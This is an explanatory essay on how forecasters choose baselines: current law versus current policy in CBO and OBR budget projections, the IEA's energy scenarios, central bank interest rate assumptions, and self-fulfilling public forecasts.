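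Supporters of the Senate's baseline had the better argument about forecasting. Congress was probably going to extend most of the tax cuts in some form, and anyone predicting the deficit in early 2025 should have allowed for that. But senators were using the baseline to estimate a bill's cost, and the objections are stronger for that purpose. The comparison with food stamps is also weaker than it looks, since scorekeepers generally count the full ten-year cost of a large spending programme when Congress first enacts it.

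The dispute does not affect how much the government will owe. Deficits with the finance title come to D + 3.5 in both columns.

### The 2012 outlook: when current law hid the problem

The 2025 argument was about how much a bill would cost, but in 2012 the choice between current law and current policy determined whether the United States seemed to have a long-term debt problem at all.

CBO's *The 2012 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2012) projected two paths for federal debt, which stood at an estimated 73% of GDP that year. The first path kept closely to current law, and debt would fall to 61% of GDP in 2022 and 53% in 2037. The second was called the extended alternative fiscal scenario, and debt would pass 90% in 2022 and approach 200% in 2037. CBO noted that some analysts would consider the second path "current policies".

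The two paths have the same ageing population and rising health care costs but differ in what lawmakers do. Income tax cuts that Congress had passed since 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2012. On the current-law path, they expired, other taxes took a growing share of incomes, and revenue reached 24% of GDP by 2037. On the alternative path, lawmakers extended nearly all the cuts, and revenue stayed at 18.5% of GDP after 2022.

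Spending also differed. Under current law, Medicare, the health programme for older people, would soon cut its payments to doctors, and automatic spending cuts from a 2011 law would take effect. Spending on everything except health care, Social Security and interest would fall to its lowest share of GDP since before the Second World War. On the alternative path, lawmakers would prevent both sets of cuts, and this other spending would return to its average share of GDP over the previous two decades.

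Differences in yearly deficits add up to a much larger difference in debt. If deficits on one path are 6% of GDP higher each year for 25 years, its debt ends up 150 percentage points of GDP higher, even if the interest rate is no higher than the economy's growth rate. The two paths in CBO's outlook were almost 150 points apart by 2037.

The current-law path in 2012 assumed that lawmakers would not cancel tax rises and spending cuts already in law. Cancelling them would have increased deficits, whereas the responses left out of the no-action epidemic projections would mostly have reduced the harm. Elmendorf (2012), then CBO's director, told Congress in his testimony, *The 2012 Long-Term Budget Outlook*, that the current-law path had lawmakers "forgoing adjustments routinely made in the past that have boosted deficits". He also warned that immediate tax rises and spending cuts would hold back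 an already weak economy, so lawmakers had a respectable reason to cancel them.

CBO published the two paths together and described the second as much bleaker. Elmendorf told Congress that many budget analysts thought the second path represented actual policy better. But someone who read only the official baseline would have concluded that the debt problem was slowly resolving on its own.

CBO said that neither path was a prediction of what lawmakers would do. The alternative path also followed current policy only selectively, because it let a temporary payroll tax cut expire and kept the 2011 law's original limits on discretionary spending. Both paths left out the damage that high debt does to the economy. CBO estimated that on the alternative path, national income in 2037 would be around 13% lower than if debt had stayed at 61% of GDP.

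Under the alternative path, debt would exceed its historical peak of 109% of GDP (CBO's figure at the time) by 2026, while under the current-law path it would be below 61%. CBO's February 2026 figure for the year is 101%, much closer to the alternative path. This doesn't prove that the alternative path's policy assumptions were right, because the government also borrowed heavily during the pandemic, which neither path included.

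### The 2026 tariff ruling: a response that began the same day

In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). On the day of the ruling, President Trump announced that he would impose a 10% global tariff under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Roll Call's *Court ruling puts federal revenue forecast on shaky ground* (2026).

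The first estimates of the damage left out any such replacement. CRFB put it at about $2 trillion over the next decade "absent alternative executive or legislative action". Fortune (2026) reported that CBO reached the same total in March for 2026 to 2036. About $1.6 trillion of that came from lost revenue and other direct effects on the budget, and the rest from interest.

By late April, CBO's director, Swagel, had a lower figure, saying the tariff changes might add $1.1 trillion to deficits. In Bloomberg Government's *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion* (2026), he stressed that CBO was not yet comfortable making a long-term estimate. According to his breakdown in Transport Topics, a freight industry newspaper, the ruling alone added $2 trillion to deficits, and the replacement measures so far would bring back $800 billion to $900 billion. Subtracting $900 billion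 from $2 trillion leaves $1.1 trillion.

The temporary authority for the Section 122 tariff ran out on 24 July. A tariff that lasts about five months could not have raised anything like $800 billion, so Swagel's figure probably included longer-lasting tariffs or assumed that others would follow. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the same law. In August, CBO expected the new tariffs to recover "a substantial share" of the lost revenue but not all, according to Fortune (2026).

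CRFB's later *Section 301 & 338 Tariffs* estimated that the administration's enacted and proposed tariffs would together raise about $825 billion less by 2036 than CBO's February baseline had assumed. Debt in 2036 would be 122% of GDP instead of 120%.

Both figures are reasonable, but they have different uses. The $2 trillion is the cost of the ruling, which a lawyer or a historian might want to know, while the $1.1 trillion is closer to what the government will have to borrow. As a forecast, the $2 trillion was already out of date on the day of the ruling, because the president had announced a replacement. CRFB's original sentence avoided this problem by giving the condition along with the number.

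By CRFB's later figures, the ruling also changed projected debt less than the first estimates suggested. The change of two percentage points of GDP is large, but the February baseline already had debt rising by 19 points over the decade.

### Fuel duty: a tax rise that keeps being due next year

Parliament requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official budget forecaster, to use the government's stated policies as the baseline for its forecasts and forbids it to consider alternatives, as the OBR's *Fuel duties* explains. The OBR can list the chance of a policy change only as a risk.

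Fuel duty is a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel. Under the government's stated policy, the rate goes up every year with retail price inflation, but no such rise has gone ahead since 2011. The OBR lists fifteen such rises that governments planned and then cancelled, the first due in January 2013 and the latest in April 2026. In 2022 ministers also cut the duty by 5p a litre for 12 months, and they have kept extending the cut since.

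In November 2025 the government planned to reverse the 5p cut in fuel duty in three steps, beginning in September 2026. It then postponed the reversal to January 2027, and in the October 2026 Budget postponed it again to July. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with that Budget, counts five delays in total. Under the latest policy, the duty will rise from 52.95p to 60.59p a litre on 1 July 2027, an increase of 14% in one day. The OBR's central forecast includes that increase because it is stated policy.

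If fuel duty stayed frozen instead, government borrowing in 2029-30 would be £4.3 billion higher. The government's main fiscal rule requires it to cover day-to-day spending from revenue that year. In the central forecast, it meets the rule with £14.5 billion to spare, but without the fuel duty rises the margin would be £10.2 billion. So about 30% of the margin depends on the kind of tax rises that governments have been cancelling for more than a decade.

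Under the stated-policy rule, postponing the rise in fuel duty has a small forecast cost, because the forecast for later years still includes the promised revenue. The latest policy costs £0.6 billion in 2026-27 and £0.8 billion in 2027-28. A year later, the next chancellor can postpone the rise again. The OBR puts the total cost of the freezes and the 5p cut from 2010-11 to 2027-28 at £139 billion, compared with raising the duty with inflation. Temporary tax cuts in the United States work similarly, since each extension looks small next to the cost of making the cut permanent.

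Under Parliament's rule, the OBR doesn't have to guess whether ministers will keep their word, but its central forecast can include revenue that few people expect the government to collect. The OBR therefore prints the margin without the fuel duty rises directly below the official one, so that readers can apply their own judgement. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the rises go ahead would expect a margin of 14.5 − 0.8 × 4.3, or about £11.1 billion.

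Fuel duty is the largest example, but the October forecast contains others. The government has extended a limit in the rules for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for the tenth year in a row, and the OBR again assumes that it will end. The OBR leaves out spending promises unless the Treasury confirms that they are firm policy. For instance, the government plans to set up a National Care Service, and the Health Foundation, a charity, has estimated that social care reform could cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year, but none of that spending is in the forecast yet. Including a doubtful tax rise in full and leaving out a likely spending increase both make future borrowing look lower.

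The OBR has also tested what happens if governments don't carry out their wider plans to reduce borrowing. Its long-term baseline starts from the March 2026 plan, in which the budget excluding interest moves from a deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2025-26 to a surplus of 1.5% in 2030-31. On that path, debt begins an unsustainable rise in the 2040s. But governments have announced similar plans since 2022 and repeatedly failed to deliver them. If the deficit in 2030-31 is still at its 2025-26 level, the rise begins in the early 2030s.

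## Current, stated and pledged policies in energy projections

Like the OBR, the International Energy Agency (IEA) has to decide which government promises to count, but for the whole world instead of one country. The IEA, an intergovernmental body with more than 30 member countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each year with several scenarios. These use the same starting data, population and economic growth, but differ in which policies they include.

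### In force, on paper or in a speech

In the November 2026 edition, the IEA sorted energy measures by how far governments had taken them.

| Scenario or case | What the IEA counts |
|---|---|
| Current Policies Scenario (CPS) | Measures firmly in place by August 2026 |
| Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) | Those measures, plus concrete proposals and official strategy documents |
| Additional Response Case | Further steps that governments have hinted at in speeches and other public statements |
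| Announced Pledges Scenario (absent in 2025 and 2026) | All announced climate targets, met in full and on time |

The IEA added a separate case, the Additional Response Case, in which governments turn the ideas in their speeches about the conflict in the Middle East into proposals and then carry them out. From late February 2026, the conflict disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and most governments concentrated on the immediate shortages.

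STEPS includes measures that had become formal plans by August, such as new renewable energy targets in Indonesia, Korea and Thailand and extra support for energy efficiency in Canada, China and Türkiye. According to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the agency's modellers consider whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow a plan to work, rather than assuming that every plan succeeds. A country's emissions may be higher in STEPS than in the CPS if its government proposes to weaken policy, for example by scrapping an efficiency standard.

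The CPS can be narrower than its name suggests. *Investor bulletin IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook*, by the Australian shareholder group ACCR, lists measures that the IEA left out of the 2025 version. They include the extension of China's carbon market to cement, steel and aluminium, an Indian carbon trading scheme due to start in 2026, and the European Union's carbon market for transport fuels, then due in 2027. The EU adopted the law creating that market in 2023, so a baseline that included all enacted law would have counted it.

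In another way the CPS is broader than current policy, because it includes some changes in behaviour. In the 2026 edition, it takes account of consumers buying more electric cars and rooftop solar panels during the Hormuz crisis, and of some countries' decisions to relax limits on coal power stations. The CPS therefore includes part of the response to the crisis, so it does not show what would happen if the world ignored it.

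### The missing pledges

The IEA published the Announced Pledges Scenario every year from 2021 to 2024. It showed what would happen if every country met its energy and climate targets, including long-term net zero emissions targets. The IEA dropped it in 2025 because many countries had not yet submitted their new climate plans for 2031 to 2035, so an update would have been incomplete.

The agency gave a different reason in 2026. It had designed that year's scenarios around promises made in response to the energy crisis, which it examined in the Additional Response Case. It discussed the new climate plans in a separate chapter and said that leaving out the scenario did not make pledges irrelevant.

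Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, still publishes results with the pledges included. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives these figures for warming by 2100:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7 °C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1 °C |
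| Meet every target they have announced | 1.9 °C |

If a country's target for 2030 or 2035 is weaker than what its policies will achieve, the researchers use the policies instead. A weak target therefore can't make the figure based on targets worse than the figure based on policies alone.

Long-term targets account for 0.5 °C of the 0.8 °C between the top and bottom rows. They are also the easiest to promise, because most of the politicians who announce them will have left office by the deadline. Climate Action Tracker warns that ambitious targets could become "empty promises" unless governments back them with credible policies.

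The IEA has been wary of net zero targets for years. By late 2019, at least 65 jurisdictions, including the EU, had set or were considering them. The IEA's *Understanding the World Energy Outlook scenarios* (2019) explained that STEPS would count a target only to the extent that a government had shown how it would meet it, for instance with a plan for heating or lorries. That seems sensible for a scenario about policy, but readers who have only the CPS and STEPS cannot see how much warming the world would avoid if governments kept their pledges.

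### A Japanese car standard

Many energy policies have a target year, so modellers have to decide what to assume after it. In 2025, the IEA illustrated its approach with Japan's fuel efficiency standards for cars. The average new car in Japan used about 5 litres of fuel per 100 km in 2016, and the standards aim to cut this to around 4 litres by 2030.

Japan meets the standard in both scenarios. After that, new cars still use about 4 litres per 100 km in the CPS, but in STEPS they keep improving, to around 3 litres by 2050.

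The STEPS figure is roughly what you get by extending the earlier trend. Going from 5 litres to 4 in 14 years is an improvement of about 1.6% a year. Another 20 years at that rate gives

4 × (4/5)^(20/14) ≈ 2.9 litres.

The two scenarios diverge slowly. If the improvement from 4 litres to 3 is steady, a new car in STEPS uses about 3.7 litres in 2035, or 7% less than in the CPS. A new car in 2050 uses 25% less. The average difference across all cars on the road is smaller in both years because many of them are older models.

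In this example, the IEA is predicting what the Japanese government will do. It reaches 3 litres in 2050 by assuming that the government will keep tightening its rules as it has before, though Japan's 2030 target does not commit the country to that figure. In 2019 the agency said the purpose of STEPS was to show the consequences of announced plans, "not to guess how these policy preferences may change in the future". Extending the trend is a reasonable guess, since governments often renew such standards, but it goes beyond any stated policy.

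The IEA has described in different ways how the CPS treats expired policies. In 2025 it wrote that time-limited policies "continue after their end-date but are assumed not to be strengthened". In 2026 it wrote that "no further action is assumed on time-limited policies once they expire", and elsewhere on the same page that the CPS assumes "no further change" in a policy after it expires.

Under the 2025 wording, a standard clearly stays at its last level, and by the same rule a subsidy with an end date would still be paid. The 2026 wording is ambiguous. "No further action" on an expired subsidy most naturally means that the payments stop, but "no further change" could also mean that a measure stays as it was in its final year, as in the Japanese example. The IEA does not say whether it changed the rule or only rephrased it.

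The answer would matter most for subsidies and tax breaks. Suppose a country pays households £1,000 towards a heat pump until 2030. If the CPS assumes the payment continues at the same level after that, it works like a current-policy baseline for this measure. If it assumes the payment stops, it works like a current-law baseline, and its projected heat pump sales after 2030 would probably be lower.

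### The 2026 results

Press reports of the 2026 edition give these results for the two scenarios.

| Result | CPS | STEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 | about 2.9 °C | about 2.5 °C |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 | about 38 billion tonnes | about 30 billion tonnes |
| Oil demand in 2035 (102 million barrels a day in 2025) | probably 106 million barrels a day | just over 101 million barrels a day |
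| Electricity's share of final energy use in 2035 (23% in 2025) | 28% | 29% |

The warming and electricity figures come from *COP31* in Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, and the emissions figures come from *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* on Révolution Énergétique, a French energy news site. The STEPS figure for oil comes from Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). The figure of 106 million barrels comes from Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth*, which doesn't name the scenario. That figure is too high for STEPS, so it probably belongs to the CPS.

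The choice of scenario matters more for some questions than for others. Electricity's share of energy use is almost the same in STEPS and the CPS, so someone planning a power grid for 2035 can rely on strong growth in either case. But oil demand peaks around 2030 in STEPS, while in the CPS the world still gets more energy from oil and gas in 2050 than it does today.

The 0.4 °C difference in warming depends heavily on emissions after 2050. If the gap in emissions widened evenly from zero in 2025 to 8 billion tonnes a year in 2050, the world would emit about 100 billion tonnes less in STEPS over that period. The IPCC's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C, so 100 billion tonnes would add less than 0.05 °C. Other gases such as methane also contribute, but most of the 0.4 °C must come from differences in emissions in the second half of the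 century. Policies counted up to a cut-off in August 2026 are very weak evidence about emissions in those decades.

Evans (2026), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, notes that the main scenarios had changed little since 2025, even though the IEA called the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history. This is partly because of the rules for counting policies. A government's decision in June to reduce its dependence on imported oil had little effect on either scenario if it had published no plan by August. The IEA also assumed that ships would be able to pass freely through the strait by the end of 2027.

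The Additional Response Case shows how much the two main scenarios may leave out. By 2035, sales of electric vehicles in energy-importing regions are about 10% higher than in STEPS, and heat pump sales are 50% higher. Global oil demand is 97 million barrels a day, 4.4 million lower than in STEPS. If the figure of 106 million barrels is for the CPS, then policies that governments have only talked about would reduce oil demand by nearly as much as the difference between the CPS and STEPS.

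The IEA also published a Low Hormuz Case to explore how the world could manage with very little oil and gas passing through the strait. Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) correctly reports its finding that, if shipping stays risky for years, the volume of oil the world needs to send through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and below 2 million by 2035. Boston 25 News' *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* reports that the IEA "forecasts" these numbers and leaves out the condition. In its main scenarios, the IEA instead assumes that the strait reopens.

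### Slower technology in the Current Policies Scenario

The 0.4 °C difference in warming between the two scenarios can't be attributed to the proposed policies alone, because the IEA also assumes that new technology spreads more slowly in the CPS.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* states that new technologies tend to be adopted more slowly in the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) than in the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) or in recent years, because of obstacles such as weak power grids, a lack of finance and the end of government support. These differences in pace are reflected in its fossil fuel projections.

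Separating the two effects would take a third run of the model, with the policies of the CPS and the technology assumptions of STEPS, because the two published figures fit more than one split. If that run gave emissions of 33 billion tonnes in 2050, faster technology would account for 5 billion of the 8 billion tonnes between the scenarios, and the extra policies for 3 billion. If it gave 36 billion tonnes, technology would account for 2 billion and policy for 6 billion.

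Even a third run would not perfectly separate the effects of policy and technology. Battery subsidies help factories expand, and larger factories make cheaper batteries, so some technological progress results from policy. The IEA also mixes the two effects by counting the end of government support among the obstacles in the CPS.

Energy demand is higher in the CPS than in the IEA's other scenarios, but the IEA warns against concluding that people live more comfortably. In some cases they drive less because prices are slightly higher, and they use more energy to keep a room equally cool because their equipment is less efficient.

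### The solar record

The IEA is cautious about new technology, and its projections for solar power have been much too low. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, as *The Economist* later pointed out. The projection implied that countries would add about 11 GW a year on average, but up to 2016 they added about three times as much.

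Later editions repeated the error. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the IEA's successive projections on one chart. In edition after edition, projected yearly installations levelled off near the latest known figure, while actual installations kept rising. From 2010 the agency's central scenario also counted announced plans, so leaving out proposals cannot explain the whole error.

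One likely cause of flat projections for solar installations is that targets and subsidies have end dates. A model driven by policy has less basis for projecting growth once the last target has passed. Another likely cause is the link between installations and price. The price of solar panels has fallen by around a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. If S is the capacity installed so far and countries add a constant amount A each year, the first doubling takes S/A years, the second takes 2S/A and the third 4S/A. Prices therefore fall more and more slowly, which makes flat installations look plausible. If installations instead grow by a constant percentage each year, each doubling eventually takes about the same time and prices keep falling quickly, so a modest error about policy can lead to a large error in projected prices.

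Hannah Ritchie, the data scientist who writes Sustainability by Numbers, found a similar assumption in the 2025 CPS. In her reading, the scenario has the world adding 540 GW of solar capacity a year until 2035, roughly what it added in 2024. Total capacity would still rise by 5,400 GW in ten years, but yearly installations, which had grown through most of the previous two decades, would stop growing.

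The IEA's solar projections in these scenarios were repeatedly too low, so a reader who wanted a forecast would have done better to raise the published figure than to use it as it was. The IEA can fairly answer that it did not present the scenarios as forecasts, and that governments adopted new support for solar power after each edition.

Despite that record, the next projected levelling-off could still happen. Solar power is now large enough to strain power grids, which it was not in 2009, and in 2026 the IEA warned that too little investment in grids and storage could delay renewable energy. Solar panels produced about 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, they would overtake coal plants by 2035 if governments carried out the policies they have announced.

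### Dropping and restoring the Current Policies Scenario

In 2010 the IEA introduced the New Policies Scenario, which counted announced plans as well as adopted measures, and made it the central scenario of the outlook. The agency's older reference scenario, which counted only adopted measures, became the Current Policies Scenario. In 2019 the IEA renamed the New Policies Scenario the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), to stress that it included only plans governments had already announced.

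The IEA dropped the CPS in 2020 and brought it back in 2025. It says it stopped publishing the scenario because the COVID-19 pandemic had thrown energy markets into turmoil and policies were changing fast. After the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the agency saw "merit in revisiting the CPS".

The IEA brought back the CPS while the United States was pressing it to change its outlooks. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said that his country would either reform the agency or leave it. The IEA didn't mention this pressure in its published reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the pressure caused the decision. But the official explanation doesn't fit 2026 well, because the IEA kept the CPS that year despite another shock to energy markets and another rush of government responses. It put the uncertain responses into a separate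 case, which it could also have done in 2020.

The source of the pressure does not determine whether the scenario is useful. The IEA had published a scenario of this kind for years before the dispute, and the CPS shows how much of a projected fall in oil demand depends on plans that governments have not yet put into effect.

### Is the Current Policies Scenario realistic?

Supporters of the restored scenario think the IEA had given too much weight to promises. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, calls the CPS a more realistic baseline. It argues that earlier scenarios rested on aspirations that no longer matched what was happening, and that unrealistic scenarios could lead governments and investors to put money in the wrong places. For example, if oil companies cancel new fields because they expect demand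 to fall, but it keeps rising, the world could run short of oil.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Climate Action Tracker, a group with very different aims. It found that climate action worldwide had stalled for five years because progress and setbacks cancelled each other out. Its projection for current policies is 2.7 °C of warming, up from 2.6 °C a year earlier and the same as it was from 2021 to 2024. Over that period, it would have been nearly correct to assume that policy would not tighten overall.

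But the complaint about aspirations applies better to the Announced Pledges Scenario than to STEPS, which does not assume that countries meet the Paris Agreement or their national climate targets.

Opponents say that the CPS is implausible. Evans says it in effect assumes that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have set out. That wording is strong, since a government can also be slow or lose an election, but the effect in the model is much the same. *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, also objects that the deployment of clean technology stays flat in the scenario.

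Governments often fail to carry out their plans, though it would be surprising if they all failed at once. Assuming that technology will spread more slowly than in recent years is harder to defend, given the record on solar power. Someone could reasonably expect little new climate policy and still expect cheap solar panels and electric cars to keep spreading, because people buy them to save money. Neither scenario describes that combination, since the CPS assumes slower technology and STEPS assumes stronger policy.

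The IEA supports neither side. It says the CPS is not a forecast, and it doesn't call STEPS one either. It also says the CPS is not "business as usual", because in parts of the energy system where new technology is already spreading quickly, business as usual would mean continued rapid change. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* says there is "no single storyline about the future of energy".

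Readers still tend to pick a main scenario. IISD calls STEPS the "central case", while NCEA treats the CPS as the realistic one. The IEA publishes no probabilities that could settle the disagreement. An investor who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and the only possibilities, would expect oil demand of about 103.5 million barrels a day in 2035, if the figure of 106 million is for the CPS. An investor who thinks STEPS is three times as likely as the CPS would expect about 102 million, the same as in 2025.

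## Forecasts that include the expected response

The IEA can publish two scenarios and leave readers to guess what governments will do, because it doesn't make energy policy. A central bank sets the interest rate used to control inflation, so to forecast inflation it has to predict its own behaviour. If prices are rising too fast, the bank will probably raise its rate, and a forecast that leaves this out will be too high.

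### Three assumptions about interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and firms find it harder to raise prices. Inflation falls, but only after a delay. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) compares studies of that delay, which find that the effect on inflation peaks after anywhere from about nine months to four years. Future interest rates therefore barely affect an inflation forecast for the next few months, but they do affect one for three years ahead.

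Central banks have used three assumptions:

- The rate stays where it is today.
- The rate follows the path that investors expect, which the bank works out from prices in financial markets.
- The rate follows the path that the bank's own policymakers think they will need to choose.

The Bank of England based its main forecasts on a constant interest rate until 2004, and the European Central Bank did so until 2006. Both then switched to the path of interest rates that markets expect, which can be very different from a constant rate. In November 2026 the Bank of England raised its rate to 4%, while the market path rose to 4.9% by the end of 2027 and was still at that level at the end of 2028.

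Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, publishes a forecast of its own policy rate. Its *Monetary Policy Report 2/2026* (2026), from June, says that policymakers kept the rate at 4.25% and expected it to be just above 4.5% at the end of the year. If the rate follows that path, they expect inflation to start falling in 2027 and reach 2.0% in 2029.

Nine months earlier, in September 2025, policymakers had cut the rate to 4% and expected to cut it further over the next year if the economy developed as projected, according to Norges Bank's *Monetary Policy Report 3/2025* (2025). But by March 2026, Norges Bank expected the rate to be between 4.25% and 4.5% at the end of the year. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and inflation excluding energy had stayed at around 3% since late 2024. A family that chose its mortgage based on the September forecast would have been wrong about the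 direction of interest rates.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, also publishes a forecast of its own policy rate, which its *What is the policy rate forecast?* describes as "an assessment – not a promise". It often adds alternative scenarios to show how the rate might change if the economy develops differently. Its inflation forecasts run three years ahead and, according to its *Monetary Policy Update* (2026), assume the monetary policy that its board currently considers well balanced.

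Of the three assumptions, a bank's own path is the closest to the expected-response forecast in the dam example, although it is a single path and not a weighted mix of several. The policymakers also know more about their own future decisions than an observer knows about a council's, but they don't know how they would react to a war that hasn't started.

When policymakers choose an interest rate path that brings inflation back to target, readers can learn little about the size of the problem from the inflation forecast alone. Norges Bank forecast 2.0% inflation for 2029 in both March and June 2026, although the outlook had worsened by June and it needed a slightly higher rate path to reach that figure.

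Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published each policymaker's view of the appropriate interest rate, without names, as dots on a chart. Each policymaker's inflation forecast assumes that person's preferred rate, even if he or she expects to be outvoted. The published forecasts therefore don't share a single rate assumption, and the median inflation forecast and the median rate may come from different people.

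### One interest rate path for three different futures

In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because the war had made energy prices so uncertain, as reported in investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026). By November it was publishing a central projection and two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, oil costs about 30% more than in the central projection and gas a little over 50% more. In the weaker demand scenario, households and companies cut their spending. The Bank of England gives these inflation rates:

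| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse scenario | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

All three rows use the same market path for interest rates. The 5.5% figure is therefore for a case in which energy prices jump again and the Bank of England does no more than investors expected before the jump. This is close to a no-action baseline in the looser sense, since it includes the expected response to today's problem but no response to the new jump.

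It is also unlikely to happen. Sarah Breeden, a policymaker at the bank, said in May that if a prolonged conflict had pronounced knock-on effects, the bank would need to act quickly and possibly forcefully. The November report states that the right policy in any of these scenarios would probably differ from the market path.

The bank therefore reruns each case with two rules for setting the rate. One sets it according to spare capacity in the economy and inflation excluding energy. The other uses the rate path that best keeps inflation near 2%, limits swings in output and avoids abrupt rate changes. Under the second rule, rates average 0.7 percentage points higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower in the weaker demand scenario. A reader can see both how bad things get on the expected path and roughly how far policy would have to move.

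### The objection to a fixed path

Suppose the Bank of England had instead assumed a constant rate of 4% in November 2026. Investors expected 4.9% by the end of 2027, which had already raised fixed mortgage rates and affected the value of the pound. A forecast using those mortgage rates and that exchange rate would combine a constant 4% rate with prices based on expected rises. If the forecasters recalculated everything as though people expected 4%, the forecast would assume expectations that investors didn't hold.

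The economist Jordi Galí (2011) made a deeper objection in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?* that applies to any fixed path for interest rates, including one that investors believe. In many models where people look ahead, such a path is not enough to determine inflation.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the interest rate always equals 2% plus the inflation people expect next year. If the central bank holds its rate at 5%, people must expect 3% inflation next year. But the model puts no limit on inflation this year, which could be 1% or 6%.

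To get a single answer, the forecaster must also specify how the bank would respond to other inflation rates. Suppose everyone knows that the bank would raise its rate sharply if inflation this year went above 1%, and cut it sharply if inflation fell below 1%. Inflation is then 1%, because in this model any other figure would lead to ever-accelerating inflation or deflation, which economists usually rule out. If the bank would react the same way around 6%, inflation is 6%. In both cases the bank's rate stays at 5%, because inflation never moves to a level that would make the bank change it.

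Galí compared three ways of building a projection that each give a single answer in more realistic models. All three had the same interest rate path but gave different projections for inflation and output. He concluded that this called into question the meaning and usefulness of such projections.

Defenders of these projections can reply that they are still useful to policymakers. If inflation falls to 1.2% on the market path, that path is probably too tight, and a committee can act on this without knowing whether the true figure is 1.0% or 1.4%. This argument works well for the weaker demand scenario but less well for the central projection, where inflation ends only 0.2 points below target. A technical choice of the kind Galí examined could turn a miss that small into an overshoot. The Bank of England similarly acknowledges that results under its policy rules can depend on interest rates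 after the forecast ends.

Galí's objection also depends on how far people look ahead. The bank's analysis of a business survey found that after a change in interest rates, the prices firms expect to charge move less than the prices they later charge. This suggests that many firms don't fully anticipate the effects of policy. If so, the problem is smaller than the most purely forward-looking models imply, but it still exists, because mortgage lenders and currency traders clearly do look ahead.

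### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Central banks publish interest rate paths partly to influence what investors expect. Hofmann and Xia (2021), in *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections*, studied the paths published in New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. They found that when a new path differed from what markets expected, expectations moved towards it, but only part of the way. Anyone who publishes a forecast therefore has to allow for people reacting to it and only partly believing it.

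Public warnings raise the same difficulty. Suppose a town's dam has a 50% chance of failing if nobody responds, and the town does more when the published risk is higher. If engineers publish a risk of *f*, the town's response cuts the true risk by a fraction 0.8*f*, to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8*f*).

| Published risk | Share by which the response cuts the risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 46% |
| 30% | 24% | 38% |
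| 36% | 29% | 36% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |

If the engineers publish 50%, the true risk falls to 30%. Publishing 30% would not fix the error, because the town would do less and the risk would be 38%. To find a figure that is still true after people have read it, set the published risk equal to the true one:

*f* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8*f*)

*f* + 0.4*f* = 0.5

*f* = 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.357

The self-consistent forecast, which comes true when people react to it, is about 36%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

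Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can, in general, account for people's reactions to it and still be correct. Some critics had argued that social scientists could not make correct public predictions because people would react and prove them wrong. Herbert Simon published a similar analysis of election polls in the same year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the shared result that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and depends continuously on the prediction, so that a small enough change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump.

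For a single risk, some published figure must match the true risk that results from publishing it, provided the true risk doesn't jump as the published figure changes. If the engineers publish 0%, the true risk will be equal or higher, and if they publish 100%, it will be equal or lower. The two must therefore be equal at some figure from 0% to 100%. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

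The two conditions guarantee that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the prediction. Suppose the town is only half as responsive as the engineers think, so that the response cuts the risk by a fraction 0.4*f*. The engineers publish 36%, but the true risk is 43%, and the self-consistent forecast would have been 42%.

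Engineers who can watch the town react and then revise their figure may not need to know in advance how it will react. In the original example, they could publish 50%, see the risk fall to 30%, publish 30%, see it rise to 38%, publish 38%, see it fall to 35%, and eventually settle near 36%. Inflation forecasters get many chances to revise in this way, but someone forecasting a single disaster may get none, particularly if the response takes years.

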